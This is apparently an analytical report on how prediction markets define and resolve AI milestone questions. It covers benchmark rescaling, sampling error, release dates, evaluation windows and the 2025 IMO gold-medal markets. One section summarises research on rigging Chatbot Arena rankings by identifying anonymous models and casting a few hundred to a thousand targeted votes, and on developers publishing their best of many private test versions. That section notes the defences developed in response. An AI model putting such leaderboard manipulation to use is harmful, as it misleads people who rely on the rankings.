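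### When the scale moves

Changes to an index can have the same effect as changes to a test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average of ten benchmarks. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, replaced three tests that the best models had nearly mastered, including a mathematics competition on which GPT-5.2 scored 97%. The replacements included unpublished physics problems on which GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 12%. The top score on the index fell from 73 to 51, which *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives as GPT-5.2's score.

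Suppose a market had opened in December 2025 on whether any model would score 75 by the following summer. The best score was then two points short, and most traders would probably have bought YES. A month later, the best score on the new version of the tests was 24 points short, although no model had become worse. The market's rule could name the old version, but then somebody would have to keep running it. The rule could instead require a model to beat GPT-5.2 by a given margin on whatever version is current. A change in the scale would affect that rule less, but the margin would still mean something different on a harder set of tests.

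Scores also shift by smaller amounts when no new version is announced. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI recalculates it as results arrive. GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points in data from 1 September 2026 and has 155 on its current page. The answer to a question with a threshold of 154 would have changed between those two readings.

### Two points above a threshold

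Even with identical settings and a perfect answer key, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's reported score on a 198-question test is 72%, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 198), or 3.2 points. If the model's true success rate is exactly 72%, a second evaluator with 198 new questions of the same kind would get a score below a 70% threshold about 26% of the time.

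That calculation understates the chance that the second run falls below the threshold, because the reported 72% is also an estimate. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times that of a single run, or 4.5 points here, which raises the chance to about 33%. The table shows the same calculation for tests of other sizes.

| Number of questions | Example of this size | Standard error | Chance of falling below, if 72% is exact | Chance if 72% is an estimate |
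|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | FrontierMath's corrected hardest tier | 7.0 points | 39% | 42% |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 3.2 points | 26% | 33% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.0 points | 16% | 24% |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.9 points | 1% | 6% |

Scores usually vary less when an evaluator reruns the same questions than when it draws a new set, and the size of the difference depends on how consistently the model answers. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on FrontierMath, but only four were the same, so results on individual problems can vary even when the totals match.

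Sampling error is smaller near the top of the scale. A score of 97% on 198 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points. If 97% is the true rate, a second set of 198 questions would give a result below a 95% threshold about 8% of the time. But that threshold allows only nine wrong answers, so a few errors in the answer key can matter more than chance. AdamK's market has a similar margin, but the AGI Score awards points for passing whole tests, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly.

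The reported score is also more likely than others to be high by chance, because traders pay attention to the first result above the threshold, which may follow several unsuccessful runs or come from the best of several settings. Resolving the market on the average of that result and a second run would reduce this bias.

Published intervals show when models are too close to separate. These are Epoch AI's figures for the leading models on its capabilities index, with GPT-5.2 for comparison, from the September data:

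| Model | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |

The top four differ by 1.4 points, while each of their intervals is about six points wide. These data can't establish which of the four was best, but they do show that all four scored higher than GPT-5.2. A market on which company led the index in September would have paid Anthropic's backers in full, even though Anthropic led OpenAI by only 0.8 points. Newer models have since reached 173.

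The intervals are much wider for METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A question on whether the model had passed four hours would have resolved YES on the central estimate, but METR's data were also consistent with a horizon of two hours.

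### How developers and voters can move a leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model optimised for conversation, which took second place. The public version later came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and changed the policy. A prediction market on the best model could have paid out based on a version that the public could not download.

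*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average. New votes after release should gradually correct this, but a market may settle before they do.

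Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. A developer can use such data to train a model to give the kind of answers visitors like. The operators replied that any developer may submit more models for testing. They also defended keeping the scores of unreleased models private, saying the public can't use those models. That policy is reasonable for a website, but a developer can still gain an advantage by choosing the best of 27 results.

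Voters can also manipulate the rankings. The models are anonymous during voting, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) reports identifying which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In the paper's simulations, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) describes a method that needed only hundreds of votes. The site calculates all the scores together, so the method could change one model's position through votes between two others.

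Both groups worked with simulations and past votes, so their results don't show that anyone has rigged the live ranking. Huang and colleagues developed defences with the ranking's operators. The operators already limited how fast people could vote and screened out bots, and they were adding logins and further checks that visitors were human. These measures raise the cost of an attack, but people can trade millions of dollars on a single leaderboard market, so a manipulator with a large position could afford to spend a lot on votes.

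## Release dates, announcement windows and late scores

A leaderboard market uses the score at one fixed time, but a question about an AI milestone usually involves at least five dates: when a model acquires the ability, when its developer releases it, when an evaluator tests it, when the evaluator announces a score, and when a judge resolves the question. Months can pass between one and the next, and the rules often don't specify which must come before the deadline.

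AdamK's rule depends on the release and the announcement. This timeline follows an imaginary model that is good enough to qualify:

| Date | What happens | Role in AdamK's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2028 | The model has the abilities, but only the company can use it | None |
| 20 December 2028 | The company releases the model | Determines which years resolve YES and starts the six months |
| March 2029 | An outside group tests it | None |
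| 15 May 2029 | The group announces a score of 97% | Must come by 20 June 2029 |
| 1 June 2029 | AdamK resolves the answers | No deadline |

The release came before 2029 began, so the answer 2029 and all the later years resolve YES. If the group had announced its score on 21 June, the model would not have counted, and the later years would have needed another qualifying release. The company could have started a new six-month window by releasing an updated version in 2029, but that would have been too late for the answer 2029.

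AdamK ignores the date the ability first existed, which outsiders can rarely establish. Some traders care about that date. One comment under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is about whether a model was "built before" the contest. The gap between ability and release can also be long. According to the rules of Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, a leak on 26 March 2026 revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos with selected users. The public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 75 days after the leak.

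### The six-month window applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5

By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues published its AGI Score about two months later, in October, well within AdamK's six-month limit. GPT-4, one of the two models that set AdamK's standard for scoring, would have missed that limit, because it came out on 14 March 2023 and received its first AGI Score about 31 months later.

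This test is slightly unfair because the definition did not exist in 2023, and the record since then is more informative. GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro each led Epoch AI's capabilities index when they came out in late 2025. Their six-month periods ended on 7 April, 18 May and 11 June 2026, and Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no score for any of them in August. But none of the three was likely to score near 95%, and evaluators would have much more reason to test a model that was likely to.

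AdamK's wording also doesn't settle whether a late correction counts. It requires a score "eventually judged to be above 95%", but announced within six months. Suppose an evaluator announces 95% in the fourth month, finds an addition error, and corrects the score to 96% in the eighth. The word "eventually" is a reason to count the corrected score, but the six-month limit is a reason to reject it. A change of this size is plausible, since Hendrycks and colleagues changed GPT-5's total by one point.

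A release late in the year delays the resolution. If a company released a model on 31 December 2026, an evaluator could announce its score as late as the end of June 2027, so AdamK could not safely resolve the answer 2027 to NO on 1 January 2027. During those months, every candidate model would already have been released, and traders would be betting on whether an evaluator would announce a high enough score for one of them in time. The price would no longer be a forecast of AI progress.

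A late score could also turn an apparent YES into a NO in AdamK's other market, on which events will happen before AGI. Suppose a model goes on sale in March, US unemployment passes 10% in May, and an evaluator gives the model 97% in August. The unemployment answer looks like a clear YES in May, but the August score makes it a NO, because AGI had already been on sale for two months when unemployment passed 10%. To be certain, AdamK would have to wait up to six months after each event before resolving its answer to YES.

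### "By" and "before"

"By 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. AdamK meant before it begins, and Manifold added this to the rule on 17 October 2025. In December 2025, the answer 2029 stood at 30% and the answer 2030 at 44%. Anyone who thought "by 2029" included 2029 would have read the market's forecast for the end of that year as 30% instead of 44%.

Markets with a calendar deadline usually include that day. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) runs until 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the listed date. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* includes the words "on or before", but gives the time as 11:59 p.m. EST, which is standard time. New York is on daylight time in June, so the deadline, read literally, was 12:59 a.m. on 18 June there. AdamK gives no time zone, so a release on the evening of 31 December in California could fall in either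 year.

Khoja's forecast has the clearest wording, "by the end of 2028", which corresponds to AdamK's answer "2029". But in a later note on the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja set the threshold at 95% or higher. A model that scored exactly 95% would fulfil that forecast but fail AdamK's test.

### When a model counts as released

AdamK requires only that customers outside the company can use the model "for commercial or consumer purposes". Polymarket has generally required more. In its 2025 market on GPT-5, Polymarket counted only a release to the general public. Open betas and waiting lists that anyone could join qualified, but closed betas and other private access did not. OpenAI also had to announce the release. A year later, in *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, a model could qualify without an announcement if the public could use it and the company's website labelled it by name. Placeholder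 text and labelling errors did not count.

These definitions classify several of the strongest models of 2026 differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the model of that name only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, at prices from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. AdamK's rule appears to count the model as released because outside customers pay for it, but Polymarket's usual rule would not.

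The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The two can score differently where the safeguards intervene. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That gap is small, but a model with an AGI Score of 96% has no margin, so an evaluator could find that the restricted version passes and the public one fails.

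It can be hard to decide whether two models are "the same". Polymarket's market on the release of Claude Mythos accepted either a model with that name or one confirmed to be the model in the March leak. Fable 5 had a different name, but Anthropic described it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was an upgrade of Mythos Preview. A strict reader could have said that an upgraded model is not the leaked one. Polymarket later described Fable 5 as "also known as 'Claude Mythos'" in its rule on restoring access, which suggests a more lenient reading.

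Polymarket's next question accepted any model that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", and one of its deadlines was 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Fable 5.1 as generally available on 1 September. If the release came that day, people who bet on the August deadline lost by one day, regardless of what they had worked out about the model.

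Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had two plausible release dates. Google gave it to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, that it already ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind programme, whose conditions include a background check and a ban on sharing access, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google made the model generally available on 10 November, according to Moon (2026) in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

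The thirteen days between Google's restricted release and its public release made no difference in the autumn. If the restricted release had come on 28 December, the same gap would have pushed the public release into the next year. AdamK would then have had to decide whether selected security teams were "customers", and one of the six answers could have depended on that decision.

Companies can also withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later on the orders of the US government. Since AdamK's rule uses the first date customers have access, a later withdrawal does not cancel the release. But the six months continue while nobody outside the company can test the model. In its market on the restoration of access, Polymarket accepted a version that excluded some customers because of their nationality.

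Finally, a developer may change a model and keep its name. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points in its April 2026 version and 155.2 in its August version. The six-point gain equals about five months of progress at the pace Epoch AI measures for the best models, 14 points a year. If a model like this qualified only after the update, AdamK would have to treat the update as a new release for the window for a score to stay open until 13 February 2027. Otherwise it would close on 24 October 2026.

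### How soon evaluators publish

Evaluators who run automated tests produce results quickly, sometimes before a model is released. Artificial Analysis (2026) has results for Gemini 3.1 Pro dated 18 February, the day before the model came out.

| Evaluation | Model | Release | Score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Results dated a day earlier |
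| Artificial Analysis index | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (restricted) | Within a day |
| Epoch AI index | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Within 20 days |
| Epoch AI index | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 August 2026 | Within 19 days |
| AGI Score | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | About two months |
| AGI Score | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | About 31 months |

Six months is more than enough for this kind of test. The AGI Score takes longer because people have to administer many of its tasks by hand, and its two past delays don't predict future ones well. Its authors were still developing the definition when GPT-5 came out, so they might score another model faster, but an outside group would first have to learn the method.

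Access probably matters more than how long the tests take. Epoch AI's September data include Fable 5 but no model with the Mythos name. A restricted sale could start AdamK's clock before most evaluators could begin testing. Developers can make exceptions, as when Artificial Analysis scored Carbon during its restricted period, but then the developer chooses who evaluates the model.

Since evaluators sometimes revise published scores, a rule with an announcement window also needs to specify whether the first score counts or the latest one before the window closes.

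### Short, long and open-ended windows

Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* has the shortest window of these markets. It covers how well the first Mythos model would do on Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard. Polymarket takes the score at noon Eastern Time on the day after the model first appears, so a model listed at 11 p.m. gets 13 hours to collect votes, while one listed just after midnight gets nearly 36. If the page is down, Polymarket waits until the end of the seventh day after the model's appearance and then resolves NO. Traders learn the outcome quickly, but an early score rests on fewer votes and may differ considerably from the model's eventual score.

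At the other end, Manifold has a market on an AI benchmark that becomes "Not Applicable" only if nothing has met its criteria by 1 January 2040. That leaves so much time that slow evaluation is unlikely to exclude a good model. But if AdamK had set no time limit, the 2027 answer could not safely resolve NO while anyone might still test a model from 2026. That could take years, as GPT-4's first AGI Score shows.

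A simple calculation shows the trade-off for windows in between. Suppose there is a 13.5% chance each month that an acceptable evaluator publishes a score. Suppose also that an AI model that should qualify always passes, while one that falls slightly short passes by mistake 5% of the time.

| Window | Deserving model counts | Near miss counts by mistake | Longest wait after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
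| 1 month | 14% | 1% | 1 month |
| 6 months | 58% | 4% | 6 months |
| 12 months | 82% | 8% | 12 months |
| 24 months | 97% | 15% | 24 months |

The monthly figure is an assumption, chosen to give a 58% chance of a YES resolution at six months, which would explain the whole gap between AdamK's market and Khoja's forecast. The true figure is probably higher, since a model thought to be AGI would attract many evaluators. At 30% a month, a model that deserved to count would have an 88% chance of doing so within six months, and a longer window would add little.

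The mistakes in the third column also add up. If three companies each released a near miss in the same year, the chance that at least one counted would be about 11% with a six-month window and 39% with a two-year window. Later evaluators would also be more likely to use newer tests, making it harder to judge whether their scores are comparable to GPT-5's. Twelve months looks like a reasonable compromise for a test that takes this much manual work, while one or two months would be enough for an automated benchmark.

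### Separating whether from when

Even with a clear rule, traders may be much better at forecasting whether something will happen than when. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, measured the difference on Polymarket, using 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets up to September 2026. They looked at 338 "deadline ladders", their term for a geopolitical question listed with several deadlines, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by the end of February, March or December.

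On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, the February answer cost 0.20, the March answer 0.63 and the December answer 0.75. Traders therefore gave a strike by the end of the year a 75% chance. If a strike did come, they gave it a 0.20/0.75, or 27%, chance of coming by 28 February. Fan and colleagues score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which splits into two parts:

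log₂(0.20) = log₂(0.75) + log₂(0.27)

The total score is −2.3 bits, where a perfect forecast would score zero. Of that total, −0.4 comes from doubt about whether there would be a strike and −1.9 from doubt about the date.

Fan and colleagues then compared prices with two forecasts, each lacking one kind of information. To measure what prices added about whether an event would happen, they used a forecast based on how often similar events happen. To measure what prices added about when, they used a forecast that spread the market's own overall probability over the period as a constant daily chance. Averaged over 12,573 daily readings of the ladders, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so about an eighth of the information concerned timing. Almost all of the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event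 more likely than not.

The study also dated 208 unscheduled events by the first public report that satisfied the market's rule, because markets can resolve much later. One day before that report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 0.5 or more for 56% of the events whose contracts were trading. The figure was 100% for 51 central bank decisions, which have dates announced in advance. Where a ladder implied a date for an event, it was typically 18 days too late.

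These results come from one site and only 45 underlying conflicts or other storylines, and the uncertainty range for the timing figure includes zero. AI releases may be easier to date because companies plan them, or harder because companies keep the plans secret. In one example that fits the pattern, a May 2026 copy of Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released by...?* shows that traders gave a release by 30 June an 89% chance and a release by 31 July a 94% chance. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 July. Traders were right that the model would come by the end of July, but they had given a July release only a 5% chance.

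AdamK's market on years is also a deadline ladder, so the same comparison is possible. The last column assumes a constant daily chance of a qualifying release from 14 December 2025, set to match the 70% chance of one before 2035.

| Qualifying release before the start of | Market price, 14 December 2025 | Constant daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 13% |
| 2028 | 19% | 24% |
| 2029 | 30% | 33% |
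| 2030 | 44% | 42% |
| 2032 | 60% | 55% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

The two columns never differ by more than five points, so the prices that the eleven traders in AdamK's market set for individual years are close to what anyone could calculate from just their overall probability of a qualifying release before 2035.

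## Case reports: the 2025 mathematics olympiad and other contested AI questions

In July 2025, two AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school pupils. At least seven prediction markets depended on how AI did there, and the same result counted as YES under some of their rules and NO under others. Because these markets all concerned one event, it is unusually easy to see how much a rule can matter.

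### Two scores of 35

On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 points. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so both scored 35.

OpenAI announced its score first, on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. It had arranged its own grading. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post on the results, reports that three former olympiad medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then agreed on a score. Google DeepMind announced its score on Monday 21 July. The contest's coordinators had graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*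 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but it did not review the system or the process that produced them. For both scores, the companies are therefore the only source for the claim that the model kept to the time limit and had no internet access.

The mathematician Terence Tao showed why such conditions matter by imagining changes to the human contest. A team leader could give the students several days for each problem, let them work together, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved anything. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might then win gold reliably. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. If a market had required the same disclosure, OpenAI's score would probably not have counted,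 and perhaps Google's wouldn't have either.

Losing one point would have reduced either score to 34, which meant silver. If a strict grader had a 5% chance of deducting a point from each of the five proofs, the chance of at least one deduction would be about 23%. OpenAI's proofs were at greater risk because they were hard to read; one reader compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances.

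The gold cut-off also changes from year to year because it depends on how well the human contestants do. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, but a similar performance would earn gold in perhaps one year in ten or one in five. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A market on the gold medal could therefore resolve correctly but provide little information about AI progress.

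### The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The largest market grew out of a public disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

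Yudkowsky and Christiano kept score in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had not forecast quite the same event. Christiano required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". If a company had built a model in October 2025 and tested it on that summer's problems in November, a success could have counted under Yudkowsky's wording but not under Christiano's. Christiano later said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts until the end of the year. At 10%, a success would have gained Yudkowsky only 0.68 bits.

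Manifold's market on the bet attracted about 2,900 traders and 5 million mana of trading. It was to resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and its rules didn't specify which of the two versions applied. One trader complained that this favoured YES, since a single lenient judge was enough. If each independently had a 20% chance of accepting a doubtful result, there would be a 36% chance that at least one would accept it. An acknowledgement from Christiano would be better evidence than one from Yudkowsky, who stood to win the bet.

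About five months before the contest, traders began to argue over whether they had to wait for it to settle the question. OpenAI had just released o3-mini, and AdamK, who later opened the two AGI markets, asked whether anyone was testing the model on the 2024 olympiad. AdamK thought a gold-medal score there should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. AdamK suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano could then declare the bet settled "at least in spirit".

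Another trader, Eric Neyman, disagreed, because o3-mini did not exist when the 2024 contest took place. Neyman had just bought 10,000 mana of NO shares, while AdamK seems to have held YES, so each was defending the reading that favored their own bet. A third trader pointed out the practical reason for Neyman's reading, which is that the solutions may be in the training data of a model trained after the contest, and it is hard to show that they aren't.

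Christiano replied to the traders on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. His reply ended the argument. The episode is also slight evidence of how AdamK might judge the AGI markets, since AdamK was willing to settle a question by its spirit when its wording supported the opposite answer. But AdamK was a trader in that market, and a market's creator may well be more careful.

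Shortly before the 2025 results, with the market at 45%, Christiano posted a much fuller standard on Manifold:

- The company must have written the software, built the computer cluster and chosen its settings before 15 July 2025.
- The system may generate many candidate proofs but must choose one per problem. Partly correct proofs earn nothing.
- The company may grade its own proofs, and Christiano will accept its conclusion if it looks defensible.
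- The system has four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- One company can't make a hundred attempts and report the best, but a hundred companies can make one attempt each.
- If a company makes its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano will assume that it didn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, unless there are clear signs that it did.

Christiano also covered incomplete reports of running time. Suppose a company reports that its system solved problem 4 at once and solved one other problem from the second day, but doesn't report how long it spent on the third. Christiano would assume that the system divided its time equally between the two slower problems, so the second solution would count only if it took no more than two and a quarter hours.

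Christiano doubted that most of these details would matter, and he was mostly right. The exception was the clause on grading, because OpenAI graded its own proofs. If the rule had required official grading, traders would have had to wait two more days for Google's result, and if Google had failed, OpenAI's score might not have counted. Christiano had published the clause before anyone knew which side it would help, so nobody could reasonably accuse him of changing the standard to fit the result.

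The price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The market later resolved YES "with Paul confirming", according to a commenter under Christiano's original post. Christiano did better on a second forecast. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, which under his definition was usually the sixth, and both systems failed to solve it. Only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on that problem, according to Willison's (2025) blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

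Some stored copies of the market show a different outcome, "resolved Dec 9" and "N/A". That outcome belongs to a duplicate market on Manifold, which for a time let users trade some questions in a second currency that they could exchange for real money. Manifold seems to have annulled the duplicate in December 2024, since the discussion on those copies stops before the 2025 contest. Anyone who relied on such a copy would wrongly conclude that the site's best-known AI question had ended without an answer.

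### A month to report the score

A user called jack wrote a tighter rule for Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had 216 traders and 150,000 mana of trading. The AI had to work within the same time limit as a human contestant but could use any amount of computing power. It could not search the internet or have access to the problems beforehand. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest, by 20 August 2025.

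The rule also excluded scores on olympiads from 2024 or earlier. That exclusion would have prevented the argument between AdamK and Neyman.

Both July results fit jack's text, so the market should have resolved YES. The only complication is that Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching olympiad questions. Jack had banned the internet and advance access to the contest problems, but not study material. Human contestants also prepare with old solutions, although they can't bring them into the exam.

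Jack chose the one-month window to leave time for publication while reducing the risk that the solutions would get into a model's training data. It turned out to be a good length, because the organisers had asked the companies that cooperated with them to wait until 28 July before announcing anything. Google got permission to announce earlier, but another company, Harmonic, waited. The contest was due to end on 20 July, so a one-week window would have closed on the 27th and excluded any company that waited as asked.

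One trader asked whether a system was allowed to make many attempts at a problem. Another replied that it depends on the form of the proof. A program can check a formal proof, so a system may try a billion times and still have solved the problem. A person has to read a proof in ordinary language, and nobody will grade ten versions. The distinction is sensible, but jack's rule did not make it.

The same rule with a higher threshold gave a different result. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required an AI to score at least as many points as the best human contestant. Several contestants had perfect scores of 42, so 35 points fell well short. The price was still 11% on 22 July, which would make sense only if another company might report a perfect score before the window closed. But only 247 mana had been traded, so the price may equally have stayed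 there because nobody had bothered to correct it.

### Models the public could already use

In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a user called Lovre asked whether members of the public could win gold with a model available before the contest. Outside testers counted as members of the public, but a company's internal systems did not qualify. The market attracted 35 traders and 10,000 mana. OpenAI and Google had both used unreleased models, so their scores could not settle the question.

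Lovre resolved the market NO on 29 July, citing MathArena, a project that tests public models on new mathematics contests. None of the models it tested came close to gold. xAI's Grok 4 scored five points out of 42 (11.9%) on the olympiad.

A trader objected that a new paper had reported better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, which the researchers had used to solve five problems. The trader asked Lovre to leave time for others to try clever prompts. Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one of the solutions 20 times. Lovre also argued that once the answers are public, a researcher can always find a prompt that works, because in the extreme case the prompt can contain the solution.

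This is a good argument, but Lovre made it after the fact. The published rule did not limit hints or attempts, and it set no deadline for the solutions. A trader who had bought YES could fairly say that a member of the public had used a public model and got five correct proofs. Lovre promised to pay everyone who had bet on YES twice what they would have won, provided the same prompt earned the same models gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems. New problems are a fair test of whether a prompt contains hidden help, though few market creators would pay for such a test.

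Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had more lenient terms, which allowed "equivalent performance on these problems after they are released". That seems to include the kind of late attempt that Lovre rejected. Traders there also argued over hints and added software, and in August they gave YES a 6% chance. They evidently expected the judge to be about as strict as Lovre, even though the terms gave the judge less reason to be strict.

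Questions about the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark could lead to the same dispute. If a question had asked whether o3 would reach 85% but hadn't set a cost limit or specified which version of the model counted, YES holders would have cited the 87.5% from its most expensive run, and NO holders would have cited the lower scores from a cheaper run and from the released version.

### Real money on the wrong sources

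In 2025, 929 traders traded about $1 million on Polymarket's olympiad market. The market would resolve YES if any AI "gets a gold medal" by 31 December 2025. The resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge (a proposed contest for AI systems) and the AIMO Prize (a competition for mathematical AI). If either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize, the market would resolve YES.

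People could read this in at least three ways. On a literal reading, no AI can get a gold medal, because only school pupils can enter the olympiad. If a gold-medal score is enough, two systems earned one in July. If the named sources have to confirm a winner, the July scores were irrelevant, since neither system had won the Grand Challenge or the prize.

The market almost certainly resolved NO, judging by its closing trades. In the last trades, around the end of the year, YES shares cost a tenth of a cent each, and one trader sold 264 of them for 26 cents in total. Under the rule of Manifold's market on the bet, 264 YES shares would have paid out in full.

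The question resolved as it did because of the sources its rule named. The Grand Challenge required a developer to release its AI as open source before the first day of the contest, and the AIMO Prize is also meant to promote open models. OpenAI and Google had not released their systems. Whoever wrote the rule probably named the two organisations because they were natural authorities on AI and olympiads, but this added their entry conditions to a question that didn't mention them. In 2021, Yudkowsky had called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a claim true when the capability existed, and he worded his own forecast to avoid it.

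Kalshi made nearly the same choice in *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. YES cost about 30 cents in the spring of 2025. A trader in jack's market noticed that real-money markets were at around 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI.

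If both groups gave a gold-medal score a 70% chance, and a false YES was very unlikely, the price formula implies that traders in the 30-cent market gave such a score only a 43% chance of satisfying the sources. Play-money traders may also have been more optimistic about AI, so the difference in rules may not explain the whole gap. But anyone who quoted the 30% as the chance of an AI scoring gold would have been badly misled, because the rule also required the score to satisfy the sources.

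### The same rule a year later

In November 2025, after both companies had announced their scores, Polymarket opened another market for 2026 and kept the same sources. By about June 2026, traders had put about $6,000 into it, and YES stood at 82 cents. AI systems then did even better than the year before. Chen (2026) reported on 22 July, in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, that the Chinese social media company RedNote got a perfect 42 with its model dots-note-3.0 at the contest in Shanghai. According to Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, official graders verified that score and a perfect score by Huawei's Celia.

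On 23 August the market was still open, and the price of YES had fallen to 15 cents on one part of the page and 22 on another. The page's commentary attributes the fall to doubts about whether an AI that had not officially entered the olympiad could win a medal. The named sources are at least as large a problem, because the Grand Challenge called for the model to be open source before the contest began, and RedNote said it would release its model as open source "in the near future".

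Once everyone knows that the milestone has happened, P(M) is 1, so the price equals P(YES | M), the traders' estimate of how likely the rule is to count it. In August that estimate was roughly one in five. In June it must have been at least about 80%, since traders would hardly have paid 82 cents otherwise.

The rule did not change between June and August. The earlier buyers were probably thinking about mathematics, while the later ones had read the sources. The earlier buyers could have taken a warning from the 2025 market, but only 99 people had traded by June, and about $4,000 of further trading moved the price by more than 60 points. The question runs until 31 December 2026.

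The table puts the main olympiad markets side by side. The outcome for jack's market applies its written rule to the July scores.

| Market | What YES required | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges success | About 5 million mana | YES, after Christiano confirmed |
| Manifold, by jack | Gold score within human time limits, reported by 20 August 2025 | 150,000 mana | YES under the text |
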